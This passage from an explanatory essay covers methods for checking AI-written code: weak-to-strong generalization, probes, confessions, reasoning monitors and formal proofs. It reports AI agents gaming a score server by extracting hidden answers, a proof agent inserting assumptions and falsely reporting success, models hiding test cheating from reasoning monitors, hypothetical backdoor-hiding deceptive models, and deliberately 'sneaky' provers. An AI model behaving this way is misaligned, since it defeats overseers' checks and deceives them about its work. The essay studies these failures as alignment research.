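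Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 short programs and get 100 of them wrong. The translator matches 99% of the labels and the simulator matches all of them, so the simulator scores better in training. If people made no mistakes, the two would score equally well.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily produce a simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can imagine a realistic failure. They considered three ways to get better labels:

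1. A person secretly plans the tampering and then labels the result. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who thinks of everything a person could think of.
2. AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate or amplification, teach people more about the world. The first AI might still learn things from its data that would take far more computing to discover in a form people can understand.
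3. People adopt whatever way of modelling the world makes the best predictions. That model might have no concept of a diamond, in which case they couldn't use it to answer the question.

For code, the first proposal would mean asking engineers to plant backdoors and label their own programs. This would probably help with every kind of backdoor an engineer could invent, which is very useful in practice, but it wouldn't help with one based on a principle no engineer knows.

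### Labels from a weaker model

Whether training produces something more like a translator or a simulator is partly an empirical question, and Burns and colleagues found a way to study it without waiting for superhuman models. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They hoped to see weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels outperforms that supervisor.

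The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a weak model on questions with correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of questions.
2. Train a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that recognised 56.6% of the pictures. A much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or about 41.5%.

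PGR measures each student against its own ceiling, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. A smaller vision model trained on the same labels had a PGR of 57.8% but recognised only 60.7% of the pictures.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and three kinds of task. These were the results in 2023:

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
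| 22 sets of language questions | About half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | A "confidence loss", to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some closer to the student | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the replies without the ratings, by 10 to 20 points |

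The last task is the reward-modelling step of RLHF, so the poorest result came from the task closest to the problem.

When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training, before it had seen all the labels once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers would expect a student trained on unlimited labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the training.

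### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss is one such constraint. It rewards the student partly for matching the weak label and partly for being confident in its own answer. On a true-or-false question, the student trains towards

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own verdict,

where the weak label is a probability and the student's own verdict is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would have pulled the student down towards 0.3, but this pushes it slightly above 0.8. The researchers raised α from zero during the first fifth of training, so the student learned what the task was before it began to trust itself.

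This raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor was paired with the strongest student. It helped little or did harm when the two models were close in ability, and Burns and colleagues reported that it didn't work on the ChatGPT preference data.

The method also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that should be labeled "true". In these experiments the share was half, so the researchers set the rounding threshold to put half of each batch on either side. Nobody knows what share of generated programs contains a backdoor. When the share isn't half, the researchers suggest estimating it from the supervisor's labels, but reviewers who miss most backdoors would greatly underestimate it.

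Burns and colleagues acknowledge two important differences between their experiments and people supervising a superhuman model. One is that their student models were poor at copying the supervisor's mistakes, while future models may be good at it. The confidence loss doesn't solve this problem. In the test where every question included the supervisor's verdict, average PGR was only about 5% even with the confidence loss.

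The other difference is that GPT-4's training data probably included people's answers to similar questions, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. Nobody has written down answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve. The image test partly addresses this, because the vision models had received no labels before AlexNet supplied them, but it still uses a task that people do well.

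### Nine AI researchers and a score

Anthropic returned to the problem in April 2026, using AI agents as the researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters, a strong one with 4 billion, and comparisons between chat replies. The agents could invent methods, run experiments and share findings. They submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score.

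Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and their best method reached 0.97. The whole run cost about $18,000.

This is an impressive result on two small models, but not all of the methods worked elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, double the code score of the human-tuned methods. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

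Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had released to customers. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions too crudely. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full study it was a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do on a released model.

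The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them, because some models were right more often.
- Some trained with many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.
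- Some extracted the secret answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time.

To illustrate the last trick, suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. Changing one prediction from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.1/20, or 0.005. An agent that changes one prediction and sees this increase knows the new answer is correct.

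None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But because the agents could submit as often as they liked, even a method that used no tricks may have scored 0.97 partly because it was the best of many attempts. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, since the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

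The methods were also still simple enough for people to understand, which helped. Wen and his co-authors expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. The server could calculate PGR only because somebody had the right answers, which nobody has for most questions about a million-line program.

### From high school to college, and from easy chess to hard

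Developers could avoid wrong labels by training only on problems that people can judge. For code, that would mean teaching a model to report faults in short programs and relying on it to do the same in long ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this idea on science, mathematics and general knowledge. They might train a model on high-school questions, for example, and test it on college ones. They measured

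supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions, after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. The result was usually between 70% and 100%.

Unlike PGR, this measure starts from what the strong model can do without any training on the task. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the untrained strong model already scores 72%, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 80%. PGR would be 75%, but this measure would give 37.5%, because training added only 3 of the 8 points available. With the weakest supervisors in the chess experiments, students sometimes did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

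Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They ranked questions from six data sets by how thousands of language models had done on them, split each set into ten difficulty levels and trained on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

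The two studies define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues used the models' own results and found that these had little to do with what people find hard. Human difficulty is more relevant to supervision because it determines which labels can be trusted. That favours the more optimistic study, by Hase and colleagues, but its questions cover a narrow range, and they noticed signs that performance may start to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

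Chess puzzles allow a test across a wider gap in difficulty, because each puzzle has a rating based on how well people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with maximum ratings that varied from 800 to 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1,500, but on those above 2,000 they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. The gap between a 40-line function and a million-line program is probably much wider.

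The training method may matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods of training on small problems improved performance on large ones, but plain imitation of correct answers did not. A form of reinforcement learning did best. Transferring a procedure to a different way of writing the same problem was harder, which is a bad sign for supervising code in an invented language.

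*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervision worked much worse when the weak model had learned from a different kind of data, and that the student sometimes became worse than its supervisor. Engineers who learned to judge code by reading other people's programs could be in the weak model's position when they review code written by a superhuman model.

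*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that no one can tell whether good performance on easy training tasks carries over to the hard task unless someone can judge the hard task. A model's skill at writing is weak evidence that performance carries over, because people can judge writing and have trained models on it directly.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's activations without relying on what it writes. They usually use a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe might classify a statement as true.

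Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct answers scored 72% on average on some of their language tasks, compared with 82% for training the whole model. When they first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with correct ones, the probe scored 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find in the model's activations. But fitting the probe still required correct answers, which people wouldn't have for a superhuman program.

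One of the methods in the 2026 Anthropic study avoids this by looking for consistency. A model's preference between two replies should stay the same when their order is swapped, and a probe can search the activations for a signal with this property without using labels. The search doesn't determine which end of the signal means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees more often with the weak supervisor. It then trains the strong model on labels, giving more weight to those on which the probe and the supervisor agree.

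A final stage rewards answers that are both consistent and confident:

score = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) · |2p₁ − 1|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first reply is better, before and after the swap. A model that gives 0.9 and then 0.2 has nearly the same opinion both times and scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that gives 0.9 both times simply prefers whichever reply comes first, and scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The complete method reached a PGR of 0.93.

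However, consistency doesn't separate truth from popular belief, because an accurate prediction of what reviewers would think is also consistent. Choosing the end that agrees with the supervisor doesn't help either, because a human simulator agrees with the supervisor more often than a direct translator does. If a model's activations contain both signals, telling them apart with a probe requires at least some cases where reviewers are wrong and someone knows the truth.

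Researchers can create the examples needed to train a probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. The probes could usually recognise deception in more realistic scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading, but the researchers didn't consider them reliable enough to serve as a defence. Engineers could similarly train a probe on backdoors they had planted, but they wouldn't know whether it would recognise other kinds.

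### Confessions and written reasoning

Training a model to admit what it has done might be simpler. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After its main answer, the model wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions or taken shortcuts. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, and a confession didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The model often admitted misbehaviour that its answer had concealed.

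Separating the two rewards makes sense because a model that loses reward for confessing will learn not to confess. But a person or another model still has to judge whether the report is honest. That's manageable when the shortcut is an empty function or a deleted test. If nobody can tell whether the code contains a backdoor, a false denial earns the same reward as a true one, so the reward doesn't favor honesty. The same problem arises in training the SmartVault's reporter.

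Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a plan to cheat. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into questions, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that reading a coding model's reasoning was a good way to catch it cheating on tests. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

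Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence when it contains an admission than when it doesn't. If a model writes that it has skipped a security check, an engineer can look at that check. Without such an admission, the program may be sound, or the model may have missed a fault or noticed one and not mentioned it. The lack of an admission is slightly better evidence of sound code when the task is so difficult that the model has to work through it in writing, and weaker evidence when developers have trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

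### A model with something to hide

The most serious objection to the weak-to-strong experiments is that the student models had no reason to withhold anything. A deceptive model could correctly answer every question that people can check, achieve a PGR of 100%, and still deny having planted a backdoor. An experiment that scores only questions with known answers would never detect that lie.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes this won't happen. They expect base models, which are trained only to predict text, to be very capable without having long-term goals of their own. Developers could first extract what such a model knows, then use it to train a trustworthy assistant. This order is reasonable, but it makes the plan depend on the most disputed question about deception. A base model might also know much less about a program than the later version that wrote it.

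*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes experiments in which training goals conflicted. Strong student models could behave well in areas their weak supervisors knew about and badly in areas the supervisors didn't. This pattern appeared in every setting tested and became stronger as the gap in ability between student and supervisor grew. The paper calls it deception, though a student could also learn where mistakes go unpunished without intending to mislead anyone.

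Elicitation can also fail without deception. A human simulator has no goals and hides nothing on purpose; it gives the answers that training rewarded. Christiano and his co-authors designed their problem around this case, so a solution would be valuable even if no model ever schemed. Showing that base models aren't deceptive would remove one obstacle, but it wouldn't rule out a human simulator.

Probes have an advantage over questions when a model is deceptive, because they don't depend on its willingness to answer. A model that intends to use a backdoor later has to keep some record of it, in its activations or in something it can read again. Researchers could train a model to plant a known backdoor and deny it, then give the model and the code to a second team and see whether that team can extract the secret. Failure would be strong evidence against the team's method, but success would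 be weaker evidence for it, because a secret researchers trained into a model may be easier to find than one the model had learned to protect.

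## Requiring proofs that a small program can check

If somebody can check every step of a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter whether its author is honest. This makes proofs attractive for code from a model that might be deceptive. Some researchers want people to refuse untrusted code unless it comes with a proof that a small, simple program can check.

People would then have to trust only the specification (a precise statement of what the code must and must not do), the program that checks the proof, and the assumptions about how the hardware behaves. Nobody would have to read the million lines of code or the proof, which might be even longer.

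### Seven instructions and their proof

The computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "proof-carrying code". They wanted to let an operating system run a stranger's code inside its kernel, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the host publishes a safety policy, and the code's author proves that the code obeys it. The host checks the proof once and can then run the code as often as it likes.

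Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give a short example. A kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user, consisting of a tag and a piece of data. Users may read their own entry, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. One user supplies a function that receives the address of the entry, a, and does the following:

1. Work out the address of the data, a + 8.
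2. Read the data.
3. Read the tag, at address (a + 8) − 8.
4. Add one to the data.
5. If the tag is zero, skip to step 7.
6. Write the new data to address a + 8.
7. Stop.

The kernel guarantees that the function may read addresses a and a + 8, and that it may write to a + 8 if the tag at a isn't zero. Working backwards from the last instruction, the checker collects everything the function needs permission to do. For every possible address and state of memory, the kernel's guarantees must imply that

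- the function may read a + 8,
- it may read (a + 8) − 8, and
- if the tag at (a + 8) − 8 isn't zero, it may write to a + 8.

The author has to prove this statement. The only nontrivial step is showing that (a + 8) − 8 equals a in the processor's 64-bit arithmetic. The rest follows from the guarantees. The checker confirms that each step of the proof uses a permitted rule of logic or arithmetic. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds to check this proof.

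Suppose an attacker deletes step 5, so the function changes the data regardless of the tag. The checker derives the requirements from the code it receives, so they now include permission to write to a + 8 in every case. The old proof doesn't establish that permission, and no valid proof could, so the kernel rejects the function. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because the kernel can also reject safe programs that arrive without a valid proof.

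This policy covers only which parts of memory the function uses. A function that added 1,000 to the data instead of one would pass, and so would a function that did nothing. To exclude them, the kernel would need another requirement, such as "if the tag isn't zero, the data ends up exactly one higher".

Longer programs are much harder to prove. For every loop, the author has to find a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats and is strong enough to support the rest of the proof. Necula doubted that this method would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that would produce the proof while translating the program.

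### Twenty-five person-years for 8,700 lines

Human experts have since proved much larger programs correct. The best-known are seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler for the language C.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives figures for the seL4 kernel as of 2009, when its team completed the first proof. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for every line of verified code. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, though the team thought it could do the same again in under ten. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them while verifying it.

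At the same rate, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,900 person-years, or 1,150 at the faster rate, and the proof would be about 27 million lines long. Reading the program once would take two and a half person-years. Until recently, then, proof was realistic only for small and very important programs.

CompCert took less work. Its main author, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq, about three-quarters of which were proof. CompCert guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the C source code requires. Researchers later tested many compilers on randomly generated programs. The seL4 project quotes their finding that CompCert was the only one in which they could find no "wrong-code errors", after about six years of processor time. This finding applied to a development version from early 2011.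 The researchers had earlier found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

The seL4 project reports a similar pattern. Nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, but the developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Release notes from seL4 (2026) also describe a critical fault that let some programs crash the kernel on older Arm processors, even in its verified versions. The proof had assumed that certain operations on the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory, would work correctly. Another critical fault, in an unverified version for Intel-type processors, could let an attacker run any code inside the kernel.

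These faults don't contradict the proof, but they show why people need to read its list of assumptions. A superhuman model searching for a vulnerability would presumably start with that list.

Companies might not need a proof about all of a million-line program. One of seL4's purposes is to keep separate programs from interfering with each other, so a company could run an unproved payroll system in a compartment with no access to the network. If the company set up the compartments correctly, the system couldn't send staff data outside the company directly, whatever its code contained. Another component would have to pass its payment instructions to the bank, and that component would need a proof or a careful review. The proofs of seL4 also don't cover timing channels, in which one program signals to another by varying how long something takes.

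### Proofs at €150

AI agents have made proofs much easier to write since late 2025. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F-star, a language for verified software, reports that agents wrote a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, with over 100,000 lines of code and proofs. Agents also wrote a replacement of similar size for the memory manager of the language OCaml.

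*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the best account of the time and money involved. Under Philipp's supervision, agents wrote most of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 facts about the code. Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. For one of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work. The supervision took about a fortieth of the developer's time, or a twentieth if one includes review and preparing the agents' instructions.

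Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of the modules, including all the communication protocols, the proofs only rule out certain failures while the program runs, such as reading outside its memory, and don't show that it computes the right thing. The agents did prove the full behaviour of some simpler parts, such as the AES encryption functions.

Success rates on benchmarks vary widely with how much the AI has to write. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) and *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on problems that came with a formal specification. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), the system had to write the specification too. Dafny, Verus and Lean are languages with built-in proof checking.

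| Source | What the AI received | What it had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues | Program and specification | The missing parts of the proof | 92.7% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | Specification | Program and proof | 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, 26.8% in Lean |
| Vempaty and colleagues | Description in words | Specification, program and proof | 7.8% |

The problems also differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall comes from writing specifications. For larger systems, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that an AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. People had already worked out which theorems to prove, and that is a large part of the job.

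A proof also has to change whenever the program does. Tweag (2026), a software company, describes this as one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, because a small change to a data type can affect many proofs. AI agents help with this as well. If they can update a proof overnight, even a company that rewrites its software every month could keep its guarantees.

Agents will cheat at proofs if the checker doesn't prevent it. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some facts, it inserted a command that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp noticed and added a rule against this to the agents' instructions. Later, an agent marked many pieces of code as outside the scope of the proof. Philipp couldn't ban this completely, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be left out. A strict checker can reject any proof that contains an unproved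 assumption, but somebody still has to look at what the proof leaves out.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Vempaty and colleagues' main finding is that a program can be "verified" without any check that its answer is correct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat another team's method on a set of short Python problems. The prover accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted ones did not state what the program's answer should be. For these, the prover had confirmed only basic facts, such as that the program would eventually stop, so the success rate was misleading. The examples in the original team's prompt did not state what the answer should be either, so the model was following its instructions.

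Even when there is a specification, it can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 can be correctly proved to meet it, even though it gives the wrong answer for 5, 3 and 7. The researchers' own system requires each proof to be linked to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

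The specification in this example is easy to repair by requiring that the answer be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. A payroll system is harder to specify. Suppose the specification requires the money leaving the company's account to equal the total of wages and taxes. A program could satisfy this while paying everyone's wages to a single employee. The company could add that each employee must receive their own wage, and define how to calculate it. But if the definition starts overtime after 40 hours and the contracts start it after 35, the AI can prove that the program meets the specification even though it underpays people. A better prover won't find this mistake, so somebody has to compare the specification with the contracts.

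Philipp found a similar mistake in real software. SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, creates its encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded and the connection seemed to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program was used with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people. The FrodoKEM module had an error that affected only its larger key sizes, and it passed both the proofs and the tests for the smallest size.

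These specifications were incomplete because they covered crashes but not the order of the values. A more complete specification might not have helped if the same agent had written it, since the agent could have made the same mistake in it. The published SSH standard defined the correct order, and OpenSSH exposed the mistake. A company with an entirely new program would have no published standard or existing implementation to check it against.

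Specifications can also be long. The main specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines in 2009, more than half the length of the C code. At the same ratio, a million-line program would have a specification of about 560,000 lines, which would take around 2,800 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. The specification would still be too long for people to read, and fewer of them would know the language it is written in.

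This is a serious problem when proving that a large program is correct in every respect, but a much less serious one when proving narrow safety properties. In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel's policy takes a few lines however long the user's program is. Proofs are therefore most useful for properties of the million lines that people can state briefly, such as "no code outside this module can open a network connection".

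### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

Mathematics is a useful comparison because a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and experts will need far longer to check it.

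Some of the results address questions that have been open for decades. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. When the article appeared, mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

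Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, so a computer can check the proof. Readers don't have to follow the argument for these results, but they still have to check that the Lean theorem matches the one in the manuscript, that its definitions are the usual ones and that the proof adds no assumptions. This can take expertise, but a claim about zeros and the number 7/8 fits on one line once the zeta function has been defined.

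For the other 58%, readers have to follow every step or rely on someone who has. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, after someone found a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. One day of checking is far too little to estimate how many errors remain, and OpenAI has warned that results without a formal proof could contain some.

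Techno-Science does not say whether any of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean version. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error in one of its steps, but it would accept a theorem stated with the wrong sign if that theorem was true and the model had proved it. That would be the mathematical equivalent of the swapped SSH values, and only a reader could notice it. A formal proof also can't show that a result is new or important.

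### Asking one question at a time

If people have to get the specification right, they may need help writing it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks users what they want before a model writes any code.

A user might ask for a site where people can share recipes. The system divides the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as the main functions and the business rules. For each topic it asks a few questions, which the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, or by saying "don't care" or "don't know". It uses the answers to decide what to ask next, then turns them into a requirements document.

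The researchers built 37 test cases from real websites. A language model played the user, and another judged what share of the intended requirements appeared in the final document. With GPT-5, the share was 67%, compared with 50% for an ordinary conversation. It rose from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code reached 60% without asking any questions.

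The questions help, but even the best documents missed a third of what the imaginary users wanted. The researchers tried the system with only one real person, on ten cases, and the documents again improved as that person answered more questions. They warn that the system could build on an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

The documents are also in ordinary language. Somebody, probably a model, would have to translate them into a formal specification before a prover could use them, and could make a mistake. Still, the approach could improve specifications by drawing out requirements that users forget to mention. A manager who orders a payroll system might never think to say that the backup tool must check a customer's identity before it deletes files, but could easily answer if the system asked. The system would then have to ask about everything important.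 Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the user answered "don't care". This worked in their tests, but a user may give that answer to a security question only because they don't understand what could go wrong.

### Proofs about the outside world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to the behaviour of AI systems in general. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that this is the only way to control AI that is much smarter than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do something mathematically impossible. They suggest training a neural network to do a task, then using AI tools to turn what it has learned into ordinary code with a proof. People would run the code instead of the network, on hardware designed to reject anything without a valid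 proof.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of such approaches. Each has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

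For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would give the range that blood sugar must stay in. The proof might show that the chance of blood sugar leaving this range is below one in a million.

Critics object that such a proof is about the model and not the patient. An infection can change how the body responds to insulin, and if the model leaves this out, the proof offers no protection. In general,

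chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong.

If there is a 1% chance that the model a proof relies on is wrong in some way that matters, even a perfect proof leaves a risk of about 1%. Andrew Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world, because people can't model it or measure its current state accurately enough.

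Supporters reply that a world model can include uncertainty, for example by requiring the AI to be safe for every patient within a wide range. A monitor can also compare what happens with what the model predicted, and switch to a simple backup if they differ too much. Engineers already rely on imperfect models when they design aircraft. These replies are good for an insulin pump, which controls only one thing, but weaker for a superhuman AI that can act in many ways, since it may find the actions that its human-approved model describes badly.

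The other main objection is that nobody knows how to write down what "safe" means. A specification that forbids all harm to people would have to define harm and state which risks people have accepted. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim to have a complete definition, and supporters generally suggest starting with narrower requirements. These can be valuable even if nobody ever solves the general problem, but a system that satisfies all of them can still cause harm that nobody thought to forbid.

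Generated code is an easier case than most, because its world model is mainly a description of a computer, which people designed and can test. Even that description can be incomplete. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could read memory cells many thousands of times to change nearby data it had no permission to touch, an attack called Rowhammer. A proof based on the usual model of memory would have wrongly ruled this out. A proof can also fail to cover timing leaks like the login page's, so Philipp had to check for them by measuring the running program.

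## Keeping generated code within human understanding

A proof of correctness could let a company run code that none of its staff have read. Some researchers think people shouldn't depend on code that nobody understands, even when there is good evidence that it works. On this view, either the model has to write code that people can follow, or people have to hold off using the code until they understand it.

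Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, take this view of the code that AI companies use to build new models. They start from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that such approval means nothing if the people giving it don't understand what they are approving. They also expect the volume of AI-written code to overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand.

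Training can make a model's work easier to follow, but a million clearly written lines of code still take 5,000 hours to read.

### Right answers that became unreadable

Training a model only to be right can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a large model from the GPT-4 family for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). In Wen's study, rewarding a model for passing simple tests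 similarly made its faulty programs more tangled.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues had the large model, the "prover", write for a much smaller one, the "verifier", which had to predict whether each solution was correct. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

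Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It learned from comparisons, like a reward model in RLHF, but known answers decided which solution was better, so people's opinions played no part.
2. The prover practised both roles through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the verifier's score and on whether the solution was correct.

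Before the next round, the researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and reset both models to their starting points. A trick that had fooled the old verifier was then much less likely to fool the new one.

If s is the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for that problem and role, the prover's reward for an above-average solution was:

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
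|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +s | −s |
| Sneaky | −s | +s |

Any solution with a below-average score earned −1, whether or not it was correct. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first and counted the verifier's score only when the solution suited the role, but this worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell the roles apart by style and learned little about mistakes.

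The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9, then multiplied 9 by five and got 36. In the third, it used five instead of three to calculate Shawna's age and did all the multiplication correctly. A reader has to go back to the question to notice that mistake.

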